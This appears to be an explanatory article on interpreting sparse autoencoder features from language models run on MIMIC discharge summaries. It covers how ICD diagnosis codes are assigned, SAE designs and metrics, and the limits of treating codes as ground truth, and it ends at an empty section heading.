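# Sparse autoencoder features from clinical notes, and diagnosis codes as their ground truth

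## Clinical notes, diagnosis codes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger network, such as a language model, as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large set. When the language model processes hospital notes, one of these features may correspond to a clinical concept, such as heart failure or an infected wound. Training does not label the features, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. They often do this by comparing the notes on which a feature fires with the diagnosis codes that the hospital filed for the same stays. These codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and studies that use them this way treat them as the ground truth, the answers assumed to be correct. Hospitals produce the codes for records and billing, not for evaluating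 language models.

### The discharge summary and MIMIC

Most of the notes in this research are discharge summaries, which physicians write at the end of a hospital stay to tell the next clinicians what happened and what to do now. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual sections: the complaint that brought the patient in, the history of the present illness, earlier illnesses, a short account of the stay, the physical examinations and the discharge diagnoses. Summaries usually also have separate lists of the drugs the patient took before admission and the drugs to take at home. The discharge diagnoses typically appear near the end as a short list in plain words, such as "acute on chronic systolic heart failure". A language model that processes the whole summary therefore has the diagnoses in its input, and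 a feature can match the diagnosis code without any clinical inference.

The prose around that list often contains typos, specialised abbreviations and bare numbers, and *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text* points out that it can convey the same information in many different ways. The same paper prints an invented fragment of a summary in which the lungs are "clear to auscultation bilaterally" and the abdomen is "soft, nontender, nondistended". Physicians type these phrases, or insert them from a template, for almost any patient with a normal examination. Record software also lets them copy text from yesterday's note or an earlier admission, and it can fill in laboratory values and medication lists automatically. One observation may therefore appear many times in a patient's record, and a diagnosis that physicians have since ruled out can remain in a copied paragraph. An autoencoder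 treats repeated text like any other frequent text, so some features will probably track a template, a section heading or the habits of one ward. Such a feature can still correlate with a disease if patients with that disease are often treated on that ward.

Most of the notes come from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, through the MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) databases. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) describes the older one, which holds de-identified data on over forty thousand critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 364,627 adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022, and includes 546,028 hospital stays. About 141,000 of those people visited only the emergency department and so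 have no hospital stay.

MIMIC-IV's clinical notes are released separately, as *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2.3 million radiology reports. The version of MIMIC-IV released in the same month had 431,231 hospital stays, so there are about 77 summaries for every 100 stays. The curators replaced each name, date or other identifier with three underscores, and they cut the Social History section because it made patients easier to recognise. A model working on these notes therefore gets very little information about the patient's housing, work or family.

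MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap for the years 2008 to 2012. The curators gave every patient a new identifier in MIMIC-IV, so nobody can match the people who appear in both. A feature behaving the same way in both databases is weaker support than it looks, because the data come from the same hospital and include some of the same patients.

### From the chart to the codes

An invented patient, a woman of 74, has long-standing hypertension and systolic heart failure, in which a weakened heart pumps out too little blood. She arrives breathless with swollen legs, and her physicians give her drugs to remove the excess fluid. On the third day her kidneys begin to fail. A physician writes "acute kidney injury, probable acute tubular necrosis". Acute tubular necrosis is the death of cells in the kidney's tubules. Her past medical history includes a pneumonia four years ago. She goes home after a week.

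Coding starts only after this. According to MIMIC's official page on *diagnoses_icd*, the table that holds the codes, the hospital bills diagnoses at discharge, and trained people determine them from the signed clinical notes. These coders did not treat the patient. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, a study of French intensive care, the treating physician chose the codes instead.

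The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issue the American rules for diagnosis coding, and the US health-privacy and billing law (HIPAA) makes them binding. Under the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), in force since 1 October 2026, the coder should review the entire record. A code may therefore rest on a progress note or a consultant's letter, while the language model in a typical study receives only the discharge summary. The coders of the MIMIC stays worked under earlier editions of the guidelines.

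*Inpatient Guidelines and UHDDS Concepts*, a study guide for trainee coders from Open Exam Prep, defines the principal diagnosis as the condition that, after study, proves chiefly responsible for the admission. "After study" means after the test results have come back, so the first guess in the emergency department does not count. Every other condition that the coder reports is a secondary diagnosis and must meet its own reporting criteria. Appearing on a list of old problems is not enough, so pneumonia from four years ago does not get a pneumonia code.

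This patient's principal diagnosis is heart failure, but the first code listed is I11.0, hypertensive heart disease with heart failure. When the classification joins two conditions by the word "with", the coder must treat them as related even if no physician has linked them, unless the record clearly states that they are unrelated. Another code, I50.23, specifies that the heart failure is acute on chronic systolic. A researcher who searched for heart failure only by looking for I50 codes in first place would miss this patient.

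The coder records her kidney damage as N17.0, acute kidney failure with tubular necrosis, although the physician called this diagnosis only "probable". The guidelines instruct hospital coders to treat a diagnosis that is still "probable", "suspected" or "likely" at discharge as if it were established. In an outpatient clinic, coders would record only the symptom or abnormal test result. By contrast, coders do not assign a code for a low sodium value, however low, until a physician indicates that it matters clinically.

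The coder also marks whether each condition was present on admission (yes for the heart failure, no for the kidneys). That flag would help show what a model could have detected on the first day, but the MIMIC-IV table has no column for it. The table does number the diagnoses for each stay, up to 39 of them, but Johnson and colleagues call the order approximate and warn that the billing department has few incentives to rank diagnoses perfectly. Coding rules also determine part of the order. In MIMIC's example, sepsis must be listed second, after the infectious agent. The code for Parkinson's disease must likewise precede the code for the dementia it causes, even if the dementia took up more of the ward's time. Studies that use the first-listed code as the principal diagnosis are therefore using an approximation.

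Finally, the stay receives a Diagnosis Related Group, a billable category that assigns an overall cost to the hospitalisation. The hospital also generates the ICD codes for billing at the end of the stay, according to the *diagnoses icd* page for MIMIC-III, the older database. The table has 651,047 rows, or about eleven codes for each of the roughly sixty thousand admissions.

The classification is a tree. American hospitals use a national version of the tenth revision, ICD-10-CM, which has 22 chapters, most of them for a body system or a kind of disease. I50.23 belongs to the chapter on diseases of the circulatory system (I00–I99). Within that chapter, it falls under the three-character category I50, heart failure, and then the subcategory I50.2, systolic heart failure. The full code is a leaf, the end of a branch, and coders may report only leaves. Researchers can use any level of the tree,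 but their choice changes the question they are asking, because a feature that separates circulatory from digestive disease is much cruder than one that separates systolic from diastolic heart failure.

The code tree also changes over time. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026) reports 190 new codes and 30 deletions for the year that began in October 2026. A far larger change came in October 2015, when the United States moved from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM. MIMIC-III contains only ICD-9 codes, but MIMIC-IV contains both revisions, which *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* dates to 2008–2015 and 2016–2019. The same disease can therefore have two codes in one database, as ordinary hypertension does with 401.9 in ICD-9 and I10 in ICD-10. *Exploring Predictive Factors for Heart Failure Progression in Hypertensive Patients*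 splits its patients by revision and excludes anyone with codes from both. Conversion tables exist, but ICD-10 is generally more detailed, so one old code may correspond to several new ones. *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data Using Generative Adversarial Networks* instead merges both revisions into broader groups called phecodes, which loses the fine distinctions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

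A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. Each position in the vector is, loosely speaking, a neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so we can't assume that it stands for one condition, such as heart failure or kidney injury. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, note that the information for a concept such as heart failure is also spread over many neurons.

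The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) gives an example from a model that assigns ICD-9 codes to MIMIC-III notes. The model scores how relevant each token is to each code, and for postoperative wound infection (998.59) it gave weight to the word "and", which has no clinical meaning by itself. Decomposing the activation for "and" with a sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for failure of wound healing. A token's activation also carries information from the words around it, and here the next word was "wound".

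An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the activation *x* into a list of feature activations *f*, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *a*)

*x̂* = *D f* + *b*

If *x* has *d* numbers and the dictionary has *m* features, then *E* is a table of weights with *m* rows and *d* columns, and *D* has *d* rows and *m* columns. The vectors *a* and *b* are constants, which training adjusts along with the weights. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and the rebuilt activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature fires, plus *b*. In ordinary autoencoders *m* is smaller than *d*, which forces the network to compress. In a sparse autoencoder *m* is larger, often many times larger, and the pressure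 comes from the loss that training minimises, averaged over all tokens:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The λ term is a penalty that discourages the use of many features. It equals the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by λ, a weight that the researcher sets. Wu and colleagues present this version in the most detail. Other designs enforce sparsity differently, such as by keeping only the *k* strongest features.

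In a toy example, the activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three feature directions: heart failure (1, 0), kidney injury (−0.6, 0.8) and wound infection (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as its rows, and *a* and *b* are zero. The three concepts share two neurons, and kidney injury and wound infection cannot be distinguished from the first neuron alone because both push it to the same negative value.

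Suppose the token "creatinine", a blood marker of kidney function, produces *x* = (−1.1, 1.7). The encoder multiplies *x* with each direction:

- heart failure: 1 × (−1.1) + 0 × 1.7 = −1.1, which ReLU turns into 0
- kidney injury: (−0.6) × (−1.1) + 0.8 × 1.7 = 0.66 + 1.36 = 2.02
- wound infection: (−0.6) × (−1.1) + (−0.8) × 1.7 = 0.66 − 1.36 = −0.70, which ReLU turns into 0

Only the kidney injury feature fires. The decoder returns 2.02 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.212, 1.616), which is close to the original, with a squared error of about 0.020. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for the active feature is 0.202, so the loss is 0.222.

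Combining 2.125 units of kidney injury with 0.175 units of heart failure reconstructs (−1.1, 1.7) exactly, but it raises the sparsity penalty to 0.230, so the loss is higher than with kidney injury alone. Training therefore favors the description with one feature, despite its small error. The penalty also lowers the best activation for kidney injury alone from 2.02 to 1.97, so this kind of autoencoder tends to understate how strongly a feature is present.

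The toy example also shows when the packing fails. If heart failure and kidney injury are both present at strength 2, the activation is (0.8, 1.6), and the encoder gives each only 0.8 because the two directions partly cancel. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the directions interfere much less. Still, the scheme relies on concepts mostly occurring one at a time, and heart failure and kidney injury often occur together in hospital patients.

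The names in the example came from outside the autoencoder. A real autoencoder receives only activations, without names or codes, and a person later interprets each feature by looking at what makes it fire. Wu and colleagues observed that only tokens related to depression activated feature 5,732, so they interpreted it as a depression feature. As Metzger and colleagues stress, each layer of interest needs its own autoencoder, and the features found there are not a full record of how the model got from the note to its output.

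### Scoring a feature against a code

A feature has an activation for every token, whereas a code applies to a whole stay. To compare them, researchers first reduce the activations to one score per note, for example the highest activation in the note. They can then pick a threshold, say that the feature "fires" on any note that scores above it, and count the notes. The invented counts below are for a heart failure feature and 1,000 notes.

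| | Heart failure code | No heart failure code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Feature does not fire | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of notes with the code that the feature fires on, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of notes the feature fires on that have the code, here 80 of 170, or 47%. So this feature catches most of the notes with the code, but more than half of the notes it fires on don't have it.

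AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen note with the code scores higher than a randomly chosen note without it, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs of notes. If we simplify the score to "fires" or "does not fire", the note with the code scores higher in 80 × 810 = 64,800 pairs and ties in 23,400, so the AUC is (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000 = 0.85.

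Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is, but AUC does not. Suppose 10 of 1,000 notes are coded for a disease, and a feature fires on 8 of those 10 and on 99 of the other 990. Its AUC is 0.85, but only 8 of its 107 firings are correct, about 7%. A feature for a rare code can therefore have a respectable AUC and still be wrong nearly every time it fires.

Clinicians use the same measures when they check codes against medical records, but there the code is the test and the record is the reference. *External review and validation of the Swedish national inpatient register* found positive predictive values of 85–95% for most diagnoses but low sensitivity for hypertension, so a missing hypertension code is weak evidence that the patient has normal blood pressure. A "sensitivity of 80%" can therefore describe either a feature measured against codes or a code measured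 against records, and neither figure can be inferred from the other.

### Text, model and patient

A study that reports a "heart failure feature" may be claiming that the note mentions heart failure, that the language model represents it, or that the patient has it. People confuse these claims because they are often true or false together, but any one of them can be true while another is false.

A careful reader can determine whether the text mentions heart failure. "No evidence of heart failure" and "mother died of heart failure" both mention it, though neither attributes the disease to the patient. A physician may also describe swollen legs, breathlessness at night and an enlarged heart without writing down the diagnosis.

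A model represents heart failure if some direction in its activations varies with the disease and not just with a string of letters. A feature that fires on "CHF" wherever the abbreviation occurs may represent only the abbreviation. The wound-healing feature that fires on the word "and" is better evidence of a medical concept, because "and" has no medical meaning, although the word "wound" was right next to it. To distinguish a concept from its usual wording, researchers need notes in which one appears without the other, such as notes that describe swollen legs without naming the diagnosis.

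Whether the patient has heart failure depends on the state of her heart, and the evidence comes from examinations, blood tests and ultrasound. The note is one physician's account of that evidence. Metzger and colleagues imagine a model whose active features represent findings such as fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart on the chest X-ray. In their view, such features may raise suspicion of acute heart failure but do not confirm it, and features in general do not establish that a model's recommendation is correct or safe.

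A diagnosis code doesn't directly settle any of these questions, because it records how a coder interpreted the written record under billing rules. *A descriptive exploratory study of how admissions caused by medication-related harm* followed 64 patients with a confirmed diagnosis of harm from their medication, and only six had a matching code. Of the other 58, 33 had the diagnosis stated explicitly in the discharge letter. A feature that correctly fired on one of those 33 letters would have been counted as wrong. The invented woman with failing kidneys has the opposite problem. Her physician wrote "probable" tubular necrosis, but her code, N17.0, omits that uncertainty, so a feature for tubular necrosis that fires on her summary is counted as correct. It would take more tests on her kidneys to find out whether he was right.

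## Training a sparse autoencoder on clinical notes

A sparse autoencoder learns only from the activations researchers give it. They choose a language model and a layer, cut long notes into pieces, collect the activations and set the number of features. Each of these steps affects which features the autoencoder can learn.

### The language model and the layer

Wu and colleagues used the last layer of a medical version of RoBERTa, a language model with 110 million parameters. This layer computes 768 numbers per token, which their ICD-9 coding system uses to score each code. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained autoencoders on ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, mainly at layers 8 and 11 of 12. Their method, CAST, trains the model to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital, while suppressing features that respond to formatting.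 Both models had already had extra training on MIMIC text, so the data for the language models, the autoencoders and the tests all come from the same hospital.

Mu and Chen conclude that layer 11 has richer clinical content than layer 8, but their results support this only for ClinicalBERT. With one of their designs, a labelling language model matched 57.6% of ClinicalBERT's features to an ICD-10 code at layer 11, against 55.3% at layer 8. For Clinical-Longformer, the layers differed by less than one percentage point with two designs, and with the third the share fell from 49.7% at layer 8 to 48.1% at layer 11. The difference between the two models was larger than the difference between layers. 55–58% of ClinicalBERT's features received a code, compared with 48–51% of Clinical-Longformer's.

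RoBERTa, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer use the words on both sides of a token. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen and Gemma models, which use only the words before it. In "no evidence of heart failure", both kinds of model can take the "no" into account at the word "failure". But in "heart failure was ruled out", a left-to-right model computes the activation for "failure" before it reaches "ruled out", so no autoencoder feature on that token can reflect the negation.

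### From notes to activations

A long discharge summary has roughly 5,000 tokens, but ClinicalBERT accepts only 512 at a time. Keeping just the first 512 would lose most of the summary, including the discharge diagnoses near the end. Mu and Chen instead split each note into overlapping chunks when they train their mortality model. With an overlap of 64 tokens, for example, a 5,000-token summary needs 12 chunks. Clinical-Longformer accepts 4,096 tokens, so it needs two.

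The overlap makes it likely that a short phrase such as "no evidence of pneumonia" appears whole in at least one chunk, but it does not carry information across the note. If the first chunk mentions that the patient came in with a hip fracture, the features of tokens in the eighth chunk cannot depend on that fact.

Mu and Chen trained each autoencoder on about 410 million tokens, whose activation vectors would take up about 1.3 terabytes at 768 numbers per token and four bytes per number. Researchers can avoid storing everything by computing activations during training. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, kept about 30,000 passages of 1,024 tokens in memory, drew batches of 2,048 tokens from them and refilled the store when it was half empty. A large store also lets each batch mix tokens from many texts, so that one note's template does not dominate an update.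 Wu and colleagues worked with less data and could store activations in advance. This cut the time for ten passes through the data from about an hour to 15 minutes, but required at least 128 GB of memory.

Some of the language model's vectors come from padding rather than from the notes. A graphics processor handles several texts at once, and they must be the same length, so software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If a batch contains a 500-token note and a 4,000-token note, 3,500 of the 8,000 positions are padding. Padding doesn't affect the language model's predictions, but the model still outputs a vector for each padding position. An autoencoder trained on these vectors will use some of its features to reconstruct them.

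Wu and colleagues trained their first dictionaries on batches dominated by padding. They later judged these dictionaries poorly trained, with many medically irrelevant features, and trained new ones without the padding. The ranking of methods in their feature-removal experiments was the same with both sets of dictionaries, so they could not have detected the error from those experiments.

The depression feature, 5,732, came from one of the faulty dictionaries, and so did the published token list for the wound-healing feature. The strongest tokens on that list include "dehiscence" (a wound splitting open), "wound" and "breakdown", but also "sex", "service", "summary" and "name", all with nearly the same activation (0.271 to 0.277). "Sex" and "service" are headings at the top of a MIMIC summary, and "name" is probably left over from a placeholder that replaced a real name. The wound-healing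 feature's response to "and" is therefore weaker evidence of a medical concept than it first appears. The depression feature is cleaner, although it also fires on "social" where the heading "social history" directly follows "depression".

Padding is easy to remove because it has no content. Templates, line breaks and de-identification placeholders are part of the note, and removing them can lose information about how the note is organised. Mu and Chen kept them when training their autoencoders, then used a language model to find the features that respond to these elements.

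### How an autoencoder chooses its active features

The encoder first computes a value for every feature, and designs differ in which of these values they keep. The table shows invented values of four features for two tokens. The features stand for infection, lung disease, antibiotics and list formatting, in that order.

| Design | "pneumonia" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Values before selection | 3.0, 2.0, 1.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
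| ReLU, trained with an L1 penalty | 3.0, 2.0, 1.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| TopK, two per token | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, two per token on average | 3.0, 2.0, 1.2, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.0, 1.0, 1.5 and 0.15 | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2 |

The L1 design keeps every positive value and relies on the penalty to remove the unneeded ones. The penalty also makes the remaining activations too low, an effect called shrinkage. Wu and colleagues also trained a SPINE autoencoder, which replaces the L1 penalty with two other terms. One limits the average activation. The other adds *f*(1 − *f*) for each feature, where *f* is the feature's activation. This term is zero when *f* is 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5, so it pushes features to be either off or fully on.

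TopK keeps the *k* highest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids shrinkage, and the researcher knows how many features are active. But it assigns the same number of features to every token, even though "pneumonia" may take more features to represent than "the".

Because each token activates a fixed number of features, almost every feature may fire somewhere in a long note. With 64 active features per token, a 5,000-token summary contains 320,000 firings, an average of 39 for each of 8,192 features. Mu and Chen had this problem when they summed activations over whole summaries for a comparison method. They dropped the method's rule of counting only whether a feature fired for any autoencoder whose summed features were more than 95% nonzero. A researcher who compares features with diagnosis codes has the same problem and needs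 to use activation strength or set a high threshold.

BatchTopK applies the budget to a whole batch. In the example, it keeps the four highest values across both tokens, so "pneumonia" gets three features and "the" gets one. According to Mu and Chen, this design helps prevent features from becoming permanently inactive. Because a token's features then depend on the other tokens in its batch, users normally switch to a fixed threshold after training.

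JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature during training. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The formatting feature in the table can therefore fire at 0.2, while the antibiotics feature stays off at 1.2. JumpReLU autoencoders are usually trained with a penalty on the number of active features rather than their total strength. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves that number unchanged, so the penalty provides no gradient for adjusting the threshold. O'Neill and colleagues used a standard workaround, treating the step at the threshold as a very short slope.

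A Matryoshka autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activation from the first group of features alone, from the first two groups together, and so on up to all the groups. The first group has only a few features to reconstruct the activation with, so it tends to learn broad concepts, and later groups add detail. In principle, an early feature could represent heart disease and a later one systolic heart failure, much like the levels of the ICD tree. But training doesn't use the ICD tree, so the two hierarchies may not match.

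Mu and Chen's Matryoshka dictionary has groups of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features, and they report a total of 10,752. This makes it about 31% larger than their TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, which have 8,192 features each. On ClinicalBERT, the share of features that received an ICD-10 code was almost identical in all three designs.

### Two recipes in numbers

| | Wu and colleagues | Mu and Chen |
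|---|---|---|
| Language model | Medical RoBERTa, 110M parameters | ClinicalBERT, Clinical-Longformer |
| Layer | Last | 8 and 11, with extra tests at 4 |
| Training notes | 38,427 from MIMIC-III | 120,000 from MIMIC-III, 80,000 from MIMIC-IV |
| Training tokens | Not stated | About 410 million |
| Features | 6,144 | 8,192 (Matryoshka: 10,752) |
| Designs | L1, SPINE | TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka |
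| Sparsity setting | λ = 0.00002 for L1 | 64 active features per token |
| Tokens per batch | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Mu and Chen used about five times as many notes but only a third more features. Their figure of 410 million tokens is the number the autoencoder processed in training (100,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each), not the size of the corpus. If their discharge summaries average about 5,000 tokens, the 80,000 from MIMIC-IV alone contain about 400 million, so the autoencoder probably processed few tokens more than once.

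The two sparsity settings are hard to compare because the number of features left active by a λ of 0.00002 also depends on the scale of the activations. But Wu and colleagues also call a feature "highly activated" if it is in the top 3.5% of the dictionary for a given token, and they add that in practice these are the nonzero features. That would allow up to 215 active features per token, more than three times Mu and Chen's 64.

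Neither pair of numbers is known to be best for clinical notes. Mu and Chen tried dictionaries of 4,096 to 16,384 features with 32 to 128 active features per token, and the AUC of their mortality prediction stayed between 0.850 and 0.858. These similar AUCs do not show that the dictionaries contain the same concepts, because most of the activation reaches the predictor unchanged whichever dictionary they use.

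Features for rare diseases are especially hard to learn from datasets of this size. A disease that appears in one of every 10,000 notes would appear in about 20 of Mu and Chen's 200,000 notes and in about four of Wu and colleagues' 38,427. Giving such a disease its own feature does little to reduce the autoencoder's training loss.

### Checking the trained dictionary

After training, researchers check how much of the original activation survives. The usual measure is explained variance, which compares the size of the error with the spread of the activations:

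explained variance = 1 − Var(*x* − *x̂*) / Var(*x*)

Explained variance is calculated from variances summed over all the numbers in the activation, and a value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time, for II-Medical-8B, a Qwen model tuned on medical text. The dictionary reached an explained variance of 0.974.

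A dictionary can explain a high fraction of the variance and still miss clinical concepts. A concept that adds strength *a* to a share *p* of the tokens contributes about *p*(1 − *p*)*a*² to the variance. At equal strength, a concept present on one token in 10 contributes about 900 times as much as one present on one token in 10,000. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct section headings and common words very well but have no feature for a rare infection.

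Wu and colleagues report test losses of 69.46 for L1 and 39.59 for SPINE. Without the variance of the original activations, readers can't tell whether these errors are large. In a more informative check, they gave the coding system the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. Its F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.262 to 0.258 with L1 and to 0.260 with SPINE. Nearly all the information that the coding system uses therefore survived, at least on average, but performance could still have dropped sharply on a few of the thousands of codes.

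For a model that predicts text, researchers can use a similar check called loss recovered. They measure how much the prediction loss rises when they replace the model's activations with the reconstruction, and compare this with the rise when they replace the activations with zeros. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with zeros, the autoencoder recovers 1 − 0.4/8.0 = 95% of the loss. Replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much that a reconstruction can score above 90% even when it clearly damages the model.

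The other routine check counts dead features, which never fire on any token and so take up space in the dictionary without describing anything. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' dictionary, about 72 of the 65,536 features (0.11%) were dead. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that dead features occur but do not count them. Mu and Chen added a term to the loss that acts on any feature inactive for more than 1,000 batches, or about 4.1 million tokens. At 5,000 tokens per summary, that is only about 820 summaries. A useful feature for a rare disease could be inactive that long, and the added term might then push it towards representing something more common.

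### Notes, medical questions and general text

Training a dictionary on notes takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use one that already exists. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied published, general-purpose dictionaries for Qwen and Gemma models to 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. This let them study eleven models without training dictionaries for each, but most of the Gemma dictionaries returned unusable values in the last layers. For the medically tuned MedGemma models, they had to use dictionaries trained on the ordinary Gemma models, and they suspect that this affected one of their results.

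O'Neill and colleagues argue that a general dictionary wastes much of its capacity on common patterns unrelated to medicine. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models and compared them with GemmaScope, a public set of general dictionaries for the same models. Their medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance at every sparsity level they tried and recovered more of the prediction loss.

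O'Neill and colleagues trained on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, some 50 million tokens, rather than on hospital notes. About 94% of the examples came from MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, and most of the rest from American licensing-exam questions. Exam questions have complete sentences and usually one correct answer, and they lack the copied paragraphs, medication lists and de-identification placeholders found in notes. The researchers also put all the examples into one format, which hospital records don't share, so that the autoencoder would not need many features for the structure of the text. Their results make it plausible that training on notes would help with notes, but a direct test would have to compare the two kinds of dictionary on the same notes. Part of the advantage is unsurprising, because a dictionary should do best on the kind of text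 it was trained on.

The published examples do differ in content. The medical dictionary has features for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the sense of taste. The GemmaScope features that fire on medical text include ones for "often", for forms of "get" and for the articles "a" and "an". But the medical dictionary also has a "lapse feature", which fires on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, conditions that have little in common besides the word. The feature's description predicts where it fires very well (an F1 of 0.97), so a high score of this kind does not mean that a feature represents a disease concept.

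O'Neill and colleagues also examined the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, *x* − *x̂*, called the residual or "dark matter". They fitted a linear map to predict this error from the original activation. If the map predicts the error well, the error contains simple directions that the dictionary could have included but did not. GemmaScope's errors were easier to predict, which supports the view that the general dictionaries had missed learnable features.

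The medical dictionaries had a smaller overall error than GemmaScope, but they left more of the activation unexplained after the linear correction. The researchers go too far in concluding that a medical dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, because nobody knows what the unexplained part contains. It may be noise, or clinical information in a form that a sum of directions cannot capture.

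The residual also limits what a feature-based explanation can cover. Mu and Chen subtract only the features they want to suppress from the activation, rather than replacing it with its reconstruction, so everything the dictionary missed still reaches the predictor. This preserves clinical information, but the prediction may rely on something that no feature describes.

### Whether retraining finds the same features

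Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data may produce a different dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, in which autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights learned substantially different sets of features. With thousands of features, many dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. One dictionary might have separate features for heart failure and kidney injury, while another might have a single feature for the two together.

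Vaidyanathan and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They compared their new dictionary for II-Medical-8B with the existing one for its parent model, Qwen3-8B-Base. For each of 17 ICD-9 chapters, they used each dictionary to calculate a direction that separates notes in the chapter from all other notes. They then measured the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The mean cosine was 0.835, with a range of 0.784 to 0.865. This is strong agreement, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0. The researchers conclude that the dictionary does not determine the chapter directions.

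The two findings are compatible because a chapter direction is not a feature. To obtain it, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the feature activations over the notes in a chapter, subtract the average over the other notes and decode the difference:

*v* = *D*(mean of *f* inside the chapter − mean of *f* outside it)

The decoder only multiplies and adds, so decoding the difference between two averages gives the same result as decoding every note first and then taking the difference. The constant *b* cancels out. This gives

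*v* = mean of *x̂* inside the chapter − mean of *x̂* outside it

If the reconstruction *x̂* is close to *x*, then *v* is close to the difference between the average original activations, which does not depend on the dictionary. Any two dictionaries that reconstruct the notes well will therefore produce similar chapter directions, even if they have no features in common.

Suppose notes from the circulatory chapter differ from other notes by (2, 2) on average. One dictionary has a heart failure feature with direction (1, 0) and a feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, with direction (0, 1). Each is 2 units stronger in circulatory notes, so together they give a chapter direction of (2, 2). Another dictionary has a single feature for both conditions, with direction (0.71, 0.71), which is 2.83 units stronger in circulatory notes. It also has features for the contrast between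 the two conditions, but these cancel out in the average. Its chapter direction is also (2, 2), so the cosine between the two chapter directions is 1. However, a researcher looking for a feature for heart failure alone would find one only in the first dictionary.

The comparison also was not strictly a retraining test, because the two dictionaries were trained on the activations of different models. The researchers also gave the dictionary the average of the activations over all the tokens in a note, although dictionaries normally learn from single tokens. Either choice could have lowered the agreement. A real retraining test would involve training several autoencoders on the same notes with different starting weights, pairing each feature with its closest match in the other runs, and reporting how many have a good match.

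Mu and Chen offer some indirect evidence that single concepts can recur across dictionaries. Features for walking or mobility were among the strongest predictors of survival in all three of their ClinicalBERT designs at layer 11. These dictionaries were trained on the same notes, so a common and clinically important concept can evidently reappear under a different design. But the features were matched only by their similar labels, and nobody compared their directions or checked whether they fire on the same notes. Until someone does, a claim about a numbered feature, such as 5,732 for depression, applies only to one trained dictionary. A claim about a chapter direction depends less on the dictionary but is much coarser.

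### Other ways to decompose an activation

The simplest alternative is to use the language model's own neurons. They need no extra training, leave no residual and do not change from one autoencoder run to the next, but their meanings are mixed. For each unit, Wu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the two tokens that activated it most strongly were. The average was 0.31 for L1 features, 0.25 for neurons and 0.26 for random directions, so the autoencoder did modestly better. Another alternative is a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A clinician could read the description directly, but it may include plausible details that the activation does not contain, and free text is harder to compare with a diagnosis code than a feature that has one number per token.

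## Tests of features against diagnosis codes

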